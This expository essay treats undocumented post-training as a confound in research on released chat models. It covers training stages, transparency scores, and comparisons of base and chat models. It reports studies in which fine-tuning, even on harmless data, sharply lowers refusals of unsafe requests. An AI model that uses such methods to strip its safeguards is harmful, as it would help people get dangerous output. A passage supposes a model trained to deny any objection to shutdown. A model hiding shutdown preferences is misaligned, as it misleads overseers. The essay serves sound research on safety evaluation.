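# Undocumented post-training as a confound in research on released chat models

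## What a released chat model has been trained on, and what its developer does not say

A chat model is a language model trained to answer as an assistant. The developer starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and then teaches it, in post-training, to follow instructions, respond in a certain manner and decline some requests. Much research on how language models behave uses open-weight chat models such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, because anyone can download them, run them and examine their internals. The developers seldom publish their post-training data.

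A behaviour in a released chat model may come from pretraining, undisclosed post-training, or both, and researchers cannot tell which from the released weights alone. In statistics, a confound is a cause that varies together with the cause under study, so their effects cannot be separated. Undocumented post-training is a confound for any experiment that tries to explain a released chat model's behaviour or to generalise from it to language models as a whole.

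### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately across a very large body of text. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token | all preceding tokens). The data are mostly web pages, code and books. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the smaller of its two new models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. The objective does not measure helpfulness or caution. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions.

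Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. Towards the end of pretraining, the developer switches to a smaller, selected mixture that is typically rich in mathematics, code and reference material, and often includes question-and-answer or instruction-like text. Models that developers release as "base models" have usually been through this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network on examples of the desired behaviour, each a prompt paired with a response written by a person or another model. The examples are formatted with a chat template, which marks user and assistant turns with special tokens and a set layout. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss usually includes only the response tokens, so the network learns to imitate the responses rather than the prompts.

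Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses comparisons. Each item holds a prompt x and two responses, one preferred and one rejected, with people or a grading model as the judge. Write

r(y) = log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ],

where p is the network in training and p₀ a frozen copy from before the stage. The number r(y) measures how much more probable response y has become since then. DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] ),

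where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the method holds the network to its starting point. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the same sort of comparisons to train a separate reward model and then trains the network to score well with it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The network writes its own answers to problems in mathematics, coding or precise instruction-following, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective is the expected reward, often minus a penalty for drifting from the starting network.

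Developers combine these stages in different ways. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six open-weight base models and the assistants their developers made from them, lists the sequences for the models with published stages. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. It then used on-policy distillation, which trained a single model to reproduce the experts' output probabilities on text the single model had written itself.

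These lists don't mention safety training because it is seldom a separate stage. Developers usually build it into the other stages, for example by including refusals among the SFT examples, marking a cautious response as the preferred one in a DPO pair, or using a reward model that penalises dangerous advice. A developer can therefore name every stage truthfully without revealing how much safety data it used, which topics the data covered, or who wrote it. The same is true of training that shapes other behaviours. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google's Gemma Team, states that the team removed post-training examples with unsafe or toxic outputs and examples in which a model misidentifies itself, and that it included data to encourage hedging and refusals so that the model would invent fewer facts. Each of these choices shapes a behaviour that researchers may later study as a property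 of language models in general.

### The confound stated formally

Let Y be the outcome of an experiment, for instance the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Suppose that Y depends on the base model i and the post-training j:

Y(i, j) = μ + bᵢ + pⱼ + cᵢⱼ + error.

Here μ is an overall average, bᵢ is the contribution of the base model, pⱼ is the contribution of the post-training, and cᵢⱼ is an interaction, the extra effect of that post-training on that particular base. To estimate these terms, a researcher would want every base model under every kind of post-training, but developers supply each base model only with its own post-training.

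| | Post-training of developer 1 | Post-training of developer 2 | Post-training of developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model of developer 1 | released | missing | missing |
| Base model of developer 2 | missing | released | missing |
| Base model of developer 3 | missing | missing | released |

Leaving the error aside, the difference between two released chat models is then

Y(1, 1) − Y(2, 2) = (b₁ − b₂) + (p₁ − p₂) + (c₁₁ − c₂₂),

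one measured number with three unknown differences behind it. Say the first model refuses 90 per cent of the requests and the second 60. Base models 30 points apart under equivalent post-training would produce that result. So would equivalent base models under post-training that differs by 30 points, and so would a first base model 20 points less inclined to refuse than the second, under post-training that adds 50 points more. In a regression, the column that codes for the base model and the column that codes for the post-training would be identical, which is what statisticians mean by perfect collinearity.

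More data of the same kind does not help, because extra prompts and repeated runs shrink only the error term. Adding another developer's chat model introduces at least two more unknowns with only one more measurement.

Bugaud (2026) ran into this problem in *Unpredictable Safety*, which compares how often five open-weight chat models from five developers complied with requests for help with harmful acts. Llama 3.3, the largest at 70 billion parameters, complied least often, in 16.0 per cent of cases on average. Mistral Nemo, the smallest at 12 billion, complied most often, in 57.4 per cent. Bugaud does not attribute this difference to parameter count alone, and points out that the models also differ in training data and RLHF.

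The problem is worse for models available only through a company's interface, because there is usually no base version to compare with the assistant. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training leads models to fabricate references, gives this as the reason for running its primary tests on open-weight models. It says that among closed models, "whether a model is post-trained is collinear with which model it is". When a developer does release the base model, the grid gains a column for "no post-training", and a researcher can measure what developer 1's procedure did to developer 1's base, but the other missing cells remain empty.

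The bundling of base model and post-training is a separate problem from the secrecy about the post-training. Full documentation would not itself supply the missing combinations of base model and post-training, but it would let other people produce them by running the published procedure on a different base model. They could also search the training data for the behaviour they had observed, and a few thousand examples of exactly that behaviour in the SFT set would explain much of it.

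### Claims the confound threatens

Undocumented post-training can confound research that tries to explain a chat model's behavior or draw conclusions about models in general. It does not confound research that only describes how a particular model behaves. For example, a hospital that wants to know how often Gemma 4 gives a wrong dose can find out by testing Gemma 4, whatever causes the errors.

Some papers claim that a behavior comes from pretraining. For example, a chat model may invent a plausible journal article when a user asks for a reference. This habit could well come from pretraining, because a network trained on millions of bibliographies can produce a convincing entry for a paper that doesn't exist. Post-training could also have created or strengthened the habit, if graders preferred answers with citations and did not check them. Both explanations predict that the chat model will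 invent the same article.

Post-training also confounds claims about language models in general. A researcher might find that Gemma 4 hedges on obscure questions and conclude that language models have some grasp of the limits of their knowledge. The conclusion may be right, but Google's post-training included data that encourages hedging, so the experiment cannot distinguish a general capacity from a taught manner of speaking. The usual remedy is to test chat models from several developers. This helps less than it appears to, because developers pursue similar goals, may use the same public datasets, and can train on the output of the same stronger models. A result that holds across five models may therefore still be caused by something their post-training has in common.

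Null results are perhaps the easiest to over-interpret. Suppose a researcher asks a chat model a thousand times whether it would object to being shut down, and it always answers that it would not. This may be because models have no preference for staying switched on. It may also be because the developer wrote a few hundred training examples with that answer, and the model would have answered differently before it saw them. The absence of a behaviour in a chat model is evidence about pretraining only if nobody trained the behaviour away, and an outsider cannot check this without documentation.

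### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of AI companies, is the broadest measurement of disclosure. It scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, computing power and training stages; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use afterwards. The research team contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six more from public material. Two team members separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. The companies were then given a chance to respond.

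The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Releasing model weights was a poor predictor of a company's score. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release theirs, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whom Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, gives Meta 31.

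The average was 58 in 2024, but part of the fall since then reflects stricter criteria, as 55 of the 100 indicators are new and only nine carried over unchanged. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged with the scoring also did considerably better. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, but Meta did and still scored about the same as them.

A total out of 100 is a loose measure of this confound, since companies also earn points for disclosing water use or a whistleblower policy. On the indicators closer to post-training, roughly half of the companies disclose their training stages and what each stage optimises, fewer than in earlier editions. Eight of the 13 list the safety mitigations they applied in post-training, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish an evaluation of how well the mitigations work. No company publishes enough for an outsider to reproduce such an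 evaluation. On the five indicators for model mitigations, one of which concerns theft of the weights, IBM earned 80 per cent, DeepSeek 20, and Meta and Alibaba zero. Even a full score would not mean that anybody could read the safety data, because the relevant indicator covers only a list of mitigations. Only IBM gives outside parties access to its training data and describes the data in enough detail for others to replicate them.

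No later edition of the Index has appeared. The version that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the same one, with scores for the flagship models of May 2025. Developers score higher in *MÖVE* (2026), a newer benchmark of language models for the German public sector that uses different questions. It includes scores for 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions drawn from the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The mean is 26.9 out of 42 points, or 64 per cent. Apertus 70B leads with 38, and two small Llama 3.2 models reach 31. A model can evidently meet many of the Act's documentation requirements while its developer keeps the post-training data private.

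Gemma 4 is a fairly good case for researchers, because Google released a base and a chat version of every size. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, reports results for both versions of all five sizes. The Gemma Team lists five kinds of content that its policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It says it used "train-time mitigations" to align the model with those policies. The sections on instruction tuning and on mitigations name no safety dataset, give no number of examples, and do not explain what the mitigations were or at which stage they were applied. For the general procedure, they refer to a "similar" approach in Gemma 3. A researcher who finds that Gemma 4 avoids some topic can use the document for little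 more than checking whether the topic falls under one of the five headings.

DeepSeek describes the process of V4's post-training in much more detail, including the infrastructure for serving the expert models during distillation. The table of contents has no heading for safety, so anything on safety data must be in another section, and the introduction's example domains for the expert models are all capabilities. DeepSeek names base versions of both models and compares them with their predecessor on its own benchmarks. By October 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), part of a regular survey of open models, covered a newer model in the family, V4.1 Flash.

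Alibaba released base versions of Qwen 3, at least at the 8-billion-parameter size that *Represented but misread* compares with its chat counterpart. But Wan and colleagues found nothing to credit under either risks or mitigations, so a difference between the base and chat models is easy to measure and hard to trace to anything Alibaba did. Llama 4 is documented even less, because Meta published no technical report for it. Researchers still use the earlier Llama 3.1 and 3.2 partly because their base versions are public.

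The pattern holds well beyond four families. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Full release is still possible. In his introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer cites a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code, and the developer of the OLMo models and the Tülu 3 recipe has the same policy. The companies' Index does not score such non-profit and academic developers, so its average describes the industry, not the full range of models available to researchers.

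### When researchers add training of their own

In many experiments, researchers train a chat model further on insecure code, medical advice or harmless tasks, and measure what changes. Each model serves as its own control, which seems to remove the confound, because the base model and the undocumented post-training are the same before and after.

The developer's training is the same before and after the researcher's fine-tuning, F, but it can still affect the result. The experiment measures Y(i, j, F) − Y(i, j), and that difference can depend on j. The simplest reason is that the refusal rate can fall only as far as its starting level allows. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on harmful examples and cut the refusal rate for unsafe instructions from 100 per cent to about 1. A fall that large is possible only if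 the developer has first trained the model to refuse nearly all such instructions. The same fine-tuning could lower the rate by at most 30 points in a model that refused 30 per cent of the time, and a reader comparing the two might conclude that the second model was more resistant to fine-tuning. Safety training may also make a behaviour harder to remove, or tie refusals so closely to a certain phrasing or template that a small change in format undoes them. Without knowing what the developer did, a researcher can report the effect of F on this model but has little basis for predicting its effect on another.

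*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme version of this with GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The main experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on versions of two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that contained no safety-related questions and had 14,624 pairs each. They trained each combination of model and dataset for five passes through the data, with five random seeds. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used an automatic judge to count how many it fulfilled. In every combination, the share rose substantially after fine-tuning, even though the training data were harmless. The share also varied considerably with the random seed. After four passes on Dolly, Llama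 fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests.

The team then repeated part of the work on GPT-4o-mini, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After training on the same harmless data, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before, the opposite of the earlier result. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was adding hidden safety moderation, either during fine-tuning or when the finished model answered. They concluded that they could not say much about how fine-tuning directly affected this model's safety.

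Their suspicion is reasonable, though the evidence for it is indirect. According to the service's log, OpenAI evaluated the new model against its usage policies before enabling it. Such a check can block a model but would not by itself make it safer, so if moderation explains the fall, OpenAI must have done something more, such as mixing safety examples into the training or filtering the output. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's original safety training may withstand harmless fine-tuning better than that of small open models. The training conditions also differed. Fraser and colleagues trained the open models in compressed form with a known method and a batch size of 64, whereas OpenAI does not specify its method and caps the batch size at 32. By contrast, when Qi and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, also through OpenAI, harmful responses increased. The model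 changed between the two studies and the service may have too, and nobody outside the company can say which made the difference.

Fraser and colleagues describe both open models in the comparison as instruction-tuned, but the repositories they link to have the names of the base versions. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* lists Llama-3.2-1B as a base model, with a separate Instruct version beside it. If the team did start from base models, those models may have failed to fulfil unsafe requests because they had not learned to follow instructions, and the 14,624 instruction-and-response pairs would have taught them to. The rise in harmful answers would then reflect better instruction-following as well as, or instead of, a loss of safety training.

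Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic GPT-4o-mini's answers were when it complied with requests for hate speech. The version tuned on Dolly, a collection of everyday questions and answers, produced insults and a death threat of a kind they had not observed in the original model. The model is unlikely to have learned these from Dolly, yet testing only the original would have given a null result, suggesting that GPT-4o-mini does not write such things.

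Fraser and colleagues recommend that research on fine-tuning and safety compare open models systematically, because the interventions on those models are known. This is true once the researcher has downloaded the model, since nobody else adds examples to the training run or filters the answers. But for most open-weight chat models, what the developer did before release is as hidden as it is for GPT-4o-mini.

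## Comparing a base model with its chat version

When a developer releases both a base model and its chat version, a researcher can download them, give them the same requests and compare their responses. This is the easiest way to find out whether a behaviour existed before post-training, because it requires no training and no help from the developer.

In the earlier formula for Y(i, j), let j = 0 stand for "no post-training", with p₀ and cᵢ₀ equal to zero. For developer 1, leaving the error aside,

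Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = p₁ + c₁₁.

The average μ and the base model's contribution b₁ appear in both terms and cancel. The difference is therefore the total effect of everything developer 1 did to this base model after saving the copy it released. If the base model refuses 50 per cent of harmful requests and the chat version refuses 90 per cent, post-training raised the refusal rate by 40 percentage points. This holds even if the developer has disclosed little or nothing about the post-training.

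Comparing the two releases cannot identify which part of post-training added the 40 points. It also cannot separate the general effect of the procedure (p₁) from its extra effect on this particular base model (c₁₁). The result is therefore weak evidence about what the same procedure would do to another base model, and even weaker evidence about another developer's procedure.

Developers' procedures differ a good deal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of the wording of refusals in safety training, reports that refusal behaviour varied substantially among several official chat models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful requests. The researchers could not trace the variation to its causes because the developers had not disclosed their data or procedures. They built their main analysis on base models, where they controlled the training themselves.

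### Refusals in base models

Base models can refuse harmful requests, although many researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) with their chat versions. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from the public benchmark JailbreakBench and used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent and the chat models 90 per cent. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests.

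Only two of the pairs fit the design exactly. Meta had released no chat version of LLaMA 1, so the team used Vicuna 7B, which an academic group had built from it. The difference within that pair therefore measures that group's post-training.

A completion counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This rule misses refusals that are phrased differently. Base models are more likely to produce these, since nobody has trained them to refuse in a standard way. LLaMA 1, for example, tended to refuse in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna gave long, moralistic explanations. Kissane and colleagues therefore expected their count of base-model refusals to be somewhat low.

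Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found similar rates in *SafeEvo*, using a different way of counting refusals. They gave base models 159 requests from HarmBench, another public set. They cut each output where the model began to write a new turn of the conversation, removed any repetition of the prompt, and ran a refusal classifier on the first 150 characters. Llama-3-8B refused 55 per cent of the requests and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 61 per cent.

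Yu and colleagues also used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to check whether the outputs were harmful. It flagged 48 per cent of Llama's and 33 per cent of Qwen's. Llama's refusal and harmful shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least six outputs must have counted as both a refusal and a harmful answer. For Qwen, at least ten counted as neither. In a base model, then, the refusal rate is not 100 minus the compliance rate, so readers comparing studies can't calculate one from the other.

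Base models evidently refuse a large share of harmful requests, so a chat model's refusal does not prove that its developer taught it to refuse. The base rate varies with the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that changing only this data cut harmful completions by base models from 9.89 to 1.01 per cent. Readers of the 2024 post also pointed out that the pretraining data of many recent base models included instruction-like text.

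Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact percentages, because small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably. In the discussion under the post, one of them gave the example of Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data. It refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant". With Vicuna's system prompt, which briefly describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence or confusion. The system prompt contains no instruction to refuse anything, yet adding it raised the refusal rate by 87 points with no change to the model's weights. The average gap between the base and chat models was about half that, at 42 points.

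### When the prompt changes along with the model

A base model may never have seen the special tokens of the chat template. Kissane and colleagues found that Qwen's base model handled the template without trouble, while Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. They gave the Gemma base model a slightly altered template, with colons after the role names and "assistant" in place of "model". Yu and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B because the base version did not reliably follow the instruction format. Their Mistral figures are therefore not evidence about a base model, even where a table labels them as base-model results.

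In a side experiment for *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran into this problem when they tested whether Qwen3-1.7B's philosophical vocabulary came from post-training. When asked what fascinates it, the chat model tends to bring up consciousness and the nature of reality. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish under the chat template, so they gave it plain text that began with an instruction to answer the following question, and left the chat model in its template.

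The word "philosophy" appeared in 34 per cent of the chat model's answers and in fewer than 9 per cent of the base model's. "Reality" appeared in 31 per cent against fewer than 9, and "experience" in 35 against 15. Both the network and the prompt had changed, and either could have contributed to these large differences. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen state that the comparison conflates post-training with the handling of the template. They suggest that showing the base model a few example exchanges in a matching format would be a cleaner test, but they did not run it.

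A better remedy is to run the chat model both with and without its template. The usual comparison then splits into two steps:

Y(chat, template) − Y(base, plain) = [Y(chat, plain) − Y(base, plain)] + [Y(chat, template) − Y(chat, plain)].

The left-hand bracket changes the weights and keeps the prompt fixed, while the right-hand bracket keeps the weights and changes the prompt.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, compared how the base and chat versions of eight models talk about themselves. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Maczan wrote ten prompts that invite self-description, and thirty others for comparison, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model in every condition. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", and whether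 it claimed experiences, as in "I feel" or "I wonder". Maczan also marked 87 of the answers by hand, and agreed with the judge model about disclaimers on all of them.

| Share of answers to self-description prompts | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Researchers usually compare the base model in plain text with the chat model in its template. Here, that comparison would show disclaimers rising by 41 points, of which 24 come with the change of weights and 17 with the template. For claims of experience, the new weights raised the rate by 9.5 points and the template lowered it by 14. The usual comparison would show only a small fall, from 5.5 to 1 per cent, and a researcher might conclude that post-training hardly affects these claims. Adding the template raised the rate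 of disclaimers and lowered the rate of claims of experience in all eight chat models.

Maczan calls the template a switch, which is a little strong for disclaimers, since more than a third of the answers contained one even without the template. The template's effect also depends on post-training, because that is usually when a network learns what the special tokens mean. The full 41 points are a fair measure of how the assistant in ordinary use differs from the base model, while the 24 points measure only how the two networks differ when they receive the same text.

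Maczan did not run the base models with the template. Doing so would show whether the template's 17-point effect depends on post-training. A base model whose pretraining data included chat transcripts might also produce more disclaimers when given the special tokens, in which case part of the effect would not come from post-training. This test would not be useful for a base model like Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which produces gibberish under the template.

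Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ran all four combinations on a much larger scale. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and chat models from 23 families predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. A model won a comparison if its predictions correlated more strongly with the human choices than the other model's did. With each model in its usual format, the base models won 213 comparisons and the chat models 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template.

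The base models therefore have an advantage whether or not the formats match, but its size seems to depend on format. The ratio of wins was nearly twice as high when the formats differed, though this ratio is a crude measure that can change a lot when many pairs are close. Shapira and colleagues say that comparing models from the same provider "directly isolates the effect of alignment", by which they mean post-training. The comparison does isolate the total effect of each provider's procedure, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure caused the effect. Their explanation is that training on human approval makes models expect people to behave as they should, but several other explanations would also fit.

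The total effect can also change direction with the task. In games that people played only once, the chat models predicted human behaviour better than the base models in 57 comparisons and worse in 14. In choices between two lotteries, they did better in 62 and worse in 28. Even in the bargaining games, the chat models were ahead in the first round and fell behind only once the players had a history with each other. A researcher who had tested only single-round games would have reported that post-training improves the prediction of human behaviour.

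### Whether a base model is attempting to answer

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) raises an objection about studies that score base models on right and wrong answers, especially in reasoning. No choice of template would remove this objection.

They start from the principle that a test should measure what training optimised. Suppose engineers train image classifiers to tell malignant tumours from benign ones, and the classifiers turn out to be bad at guessing the sex of older patients. This would not show that such classifiers are biased about sex, because nobody trained them to predict it. A classifier trained to predict sex might not have the same weakness.

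Pretraining rewards a probable continuation, whether or not it is correct. Good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of the mistake, so when a base model continues a multiple-choice question with "C", the text it would generate next may explain that C is a common error. A program that reads only the letter will record this as a failed attempt at the question. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. They conclude that a base model's errors do not reveal the limits of its reasoning, and that findings about base models cannot be assumed to hold for chat models.

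An experiment on 13 base models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families illustrates the argument. Each prompt gave a conditional, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner", then a second premise, and stopped after the word "Therefore". In 7,600 prompts the second premise was that Ann had lunch, from which it follows that Sam made dinner. In another 7,600 it was that Sam made dinner, from which nothing follows about Ann. A simple copying rule can complete both kinds of prompt by writing the name that has appeared only once so far and repeating the words that came after it. The rule produces a valid conclusion for the first premise and a fallacy for the second. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds exactly as the rule predicts.

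This is good evidence that a base model can produce valid conclusions without any sensitivity to validity. But the experiment included no chat models, so it does not show that post-training makes a difference. A chat model might commit the same fallacy, as many people do.

The argument also goes too far in treating correct answers as a coincidental by-product. Pretraining does not reward correctness as such, but a network that can do the arithmetic will predict the next line of a worked solution better than one that cannot, so pretraining can produce the skill. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 tries at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. The base version of Kimi-K2, a very large Chinese model, solved 98.86 per cent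 with no examples in the prompt. Some of those problems may have been in its training data, but the kind of copying rule Chan and colleagues describe could not produce such a score. A base model's success on a problem that copying cannot solve is therefore decent evidence of ability, though the objection still holds for failure, which is poor evidence of inability.

If a chat model scores higher than its base model, post-training may have improved its reasoning, made it more likely to answer the question, or both. This ambiguity is much less of a problem for studies of refusals or disclaimers, because they count what a model writes in response to a given prompt and need not assume that it was trying to do anything.

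One reply is that researchers can make a base model's task clear with few-shot prompting, in which several solved examples precede the question. Chan and colleagues accept that this could work in principle, but object that a model may merely copy the examples' format or how often each answer appears in them.

Munjal and colleagues' results give a further reason for caution, because examples affect the two kinds of model unequally. On GSM8K without examples, the chat version of Llama 3 70B scored about 33 points below its base version. With eight examples the gap was about 4 points, 91.5 per cent against 95.4. The examples raised the base model's score by less than 5 points and the chat model's by more than 30. Examples do not always help a base model. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, they raised the score of Kimi-K2's base version from 76 to 89 per cent, but lowered that of the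 3-billion-parameter Llama from 62 to 46. Because few-shot prompting can itself change the result of a comparison, a careful study would report scores with and without it.

The same study shows that factors other than post-training can affect such a comparison. The base models used a decoding method that starts a separate answer from each of the most probable first tokens, while the chat models used ordinary random sampling, so some of the base models' advantage may come from the method. The measured gap also depended on the grading program. On a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, the chat version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below the base version with one grader and 0.8 points below with another. Munjal and colleagues make no claim about which component of post-training caused the differences.

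Another reply is to dispense with written answers and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible ones. Shapira and colleagues did this. For each decision they took the model's probability for each permitted word, such as "accept" or "reject", and divided the probability of accepting by the sum:

p_accept = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)].

The method works the same way for both kinds of model and involves no sampling. It does not fully answer the objection, since a model may give "C" a high probability because it is predicting a text in which C is the wrong answer. The method can also mislead when the model was unlikely to give any of the permitted answers. If "accept" has a probability of 3 per cent and "reject" 1 per cent, the formula gives 75 per cent for acceptance, although the model would have written something else 96 times in 100.

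Shapira and colleagues guarded against this by dropping a pair of models from a game if either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the permitted words. Base models passed only when the prompt ended in a partly completed data field for the decision. When the researchers replaced the field with an unstructured ending, the probability on the permitted words fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent.

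Their task also suits base models unusually well, because predicting what a person did next is close to what pretraining optimises for. The objection about attempts therefore hardly applies here, though it would fully apply if somebody used the same formula to score answers to a logic test.

Chan and colleagues recommend that research on reasoning prioritise chat models, since developers have trained these to answer correctly. This is sensible advice for studying reasoning ability, but in a study of where a behaviour comes from, undisclosed post-training could explain what a chat model does. The base model is harder to test fairly, but it is needed to measure behaviour from before post-training.

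### Telling discrimination from readiness to say yes

Even when both models answer every question, a single rate can hide what post-training changed. If the task is to say whether a short program contains a bug, post-training might make the model better at telling faulty programs from sound ones, or it might only change how readily the model says "yes". Refusal rates are ambiguous in the same way. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a falling refusal rate cannot show whether a model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or merely refuses less.

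Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two with a pair of rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty programs that the model calls faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound programs that it calls faulty. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

and the criterion is

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. (The criterion c is unrelated to the interaction cᵢⱼ.) The theory assumes that each program produces some evidence for a bug, that the amounts for faulty and sound programs follow two normal curves of equal width, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint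 between them. The criterion is negative when the model is biased towards answering "yes" and positive when it is biased towards "no".

Take an invented example:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Chat model | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The chat model discriminates better than the base model, but it finds fewer bugs because its threshold for reporting one is much higher. A researcher who tested only faulty programs would see detection fall from 80 to 60 per cent and wrongly conclude that post-training had damaged the ability to detect bugs. If the threshold had moved to its new position but d′ had stayed at 1.10, hits would have fallen further, to about 51 per cent, and false alarms would have fallen less, to about 14 per cent.

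The same calculation works for the refusals that Kissane and colleagues counted, with refusals of harmful requests as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.83 and a c of about 0.97. The chat models refused 90 per cent and 3 per cent, which gives about 3.16 and 0.30. By this measure, post-training made the models more willing to refuse and also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it had only lowered the threshold until the models refused 90 per cent of harmful requests, they would also have refused about 29 per cent of harmless ones.

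These figures are rough, because they pool three different pairs and because z is very sensitive to small changes near zero. They also depend on the choice of harmless requests, which here were everyday instructions that nobody would mistake for dangerous ones. Harmless requests that sound dangerous can give different results. When Yu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on examples of refusals, the share of such requests it refused rose from 0.8 to 18.8 per cent.

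d′ and c also can't correct for a bad prompt. Suppose the base model in the invented example produces gibberish half the time under the chat template, and the researcher's program records gibberish as "no". Its hit rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent and its false alarm rate from 40 to 20 per cent. Its d′ drops from 1.10 to 0.59 and its c rises from −0.29 to 0.55, so the model looks less able and more cautious, although its ability and caution are unchanged in the answers it does give. Neither number means much unless the researcher also reports the share of unusable outputs separately for each model.

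## Why a released base model is not an untouched control

Developers now put instruction-like text into the training that produces a base model. A recent base model therefore usually doesn't show what a network learns from ordinary text before anyone tries to turn it into an assistant, though researchers often treat it that way. Comparing it with its chat version measures only what the developer did after saving the base model.

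In the earlier notation, split the base model's contribution into two parts,

bᵢ = gᵢ + mᵢ,

where gᵢ comes from ordinary text and mᵢ from text that resembles an assistant's work. Both parts cancel when a researcher subtracts the base model's score from the chat model's. If mᵢ is large, the two versions will behave alike, and the researcher may conclude that the behaviour arises from ordinary text when the developer had in fact taught it shortly before the release.

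### How assistant-like text gets into a base model

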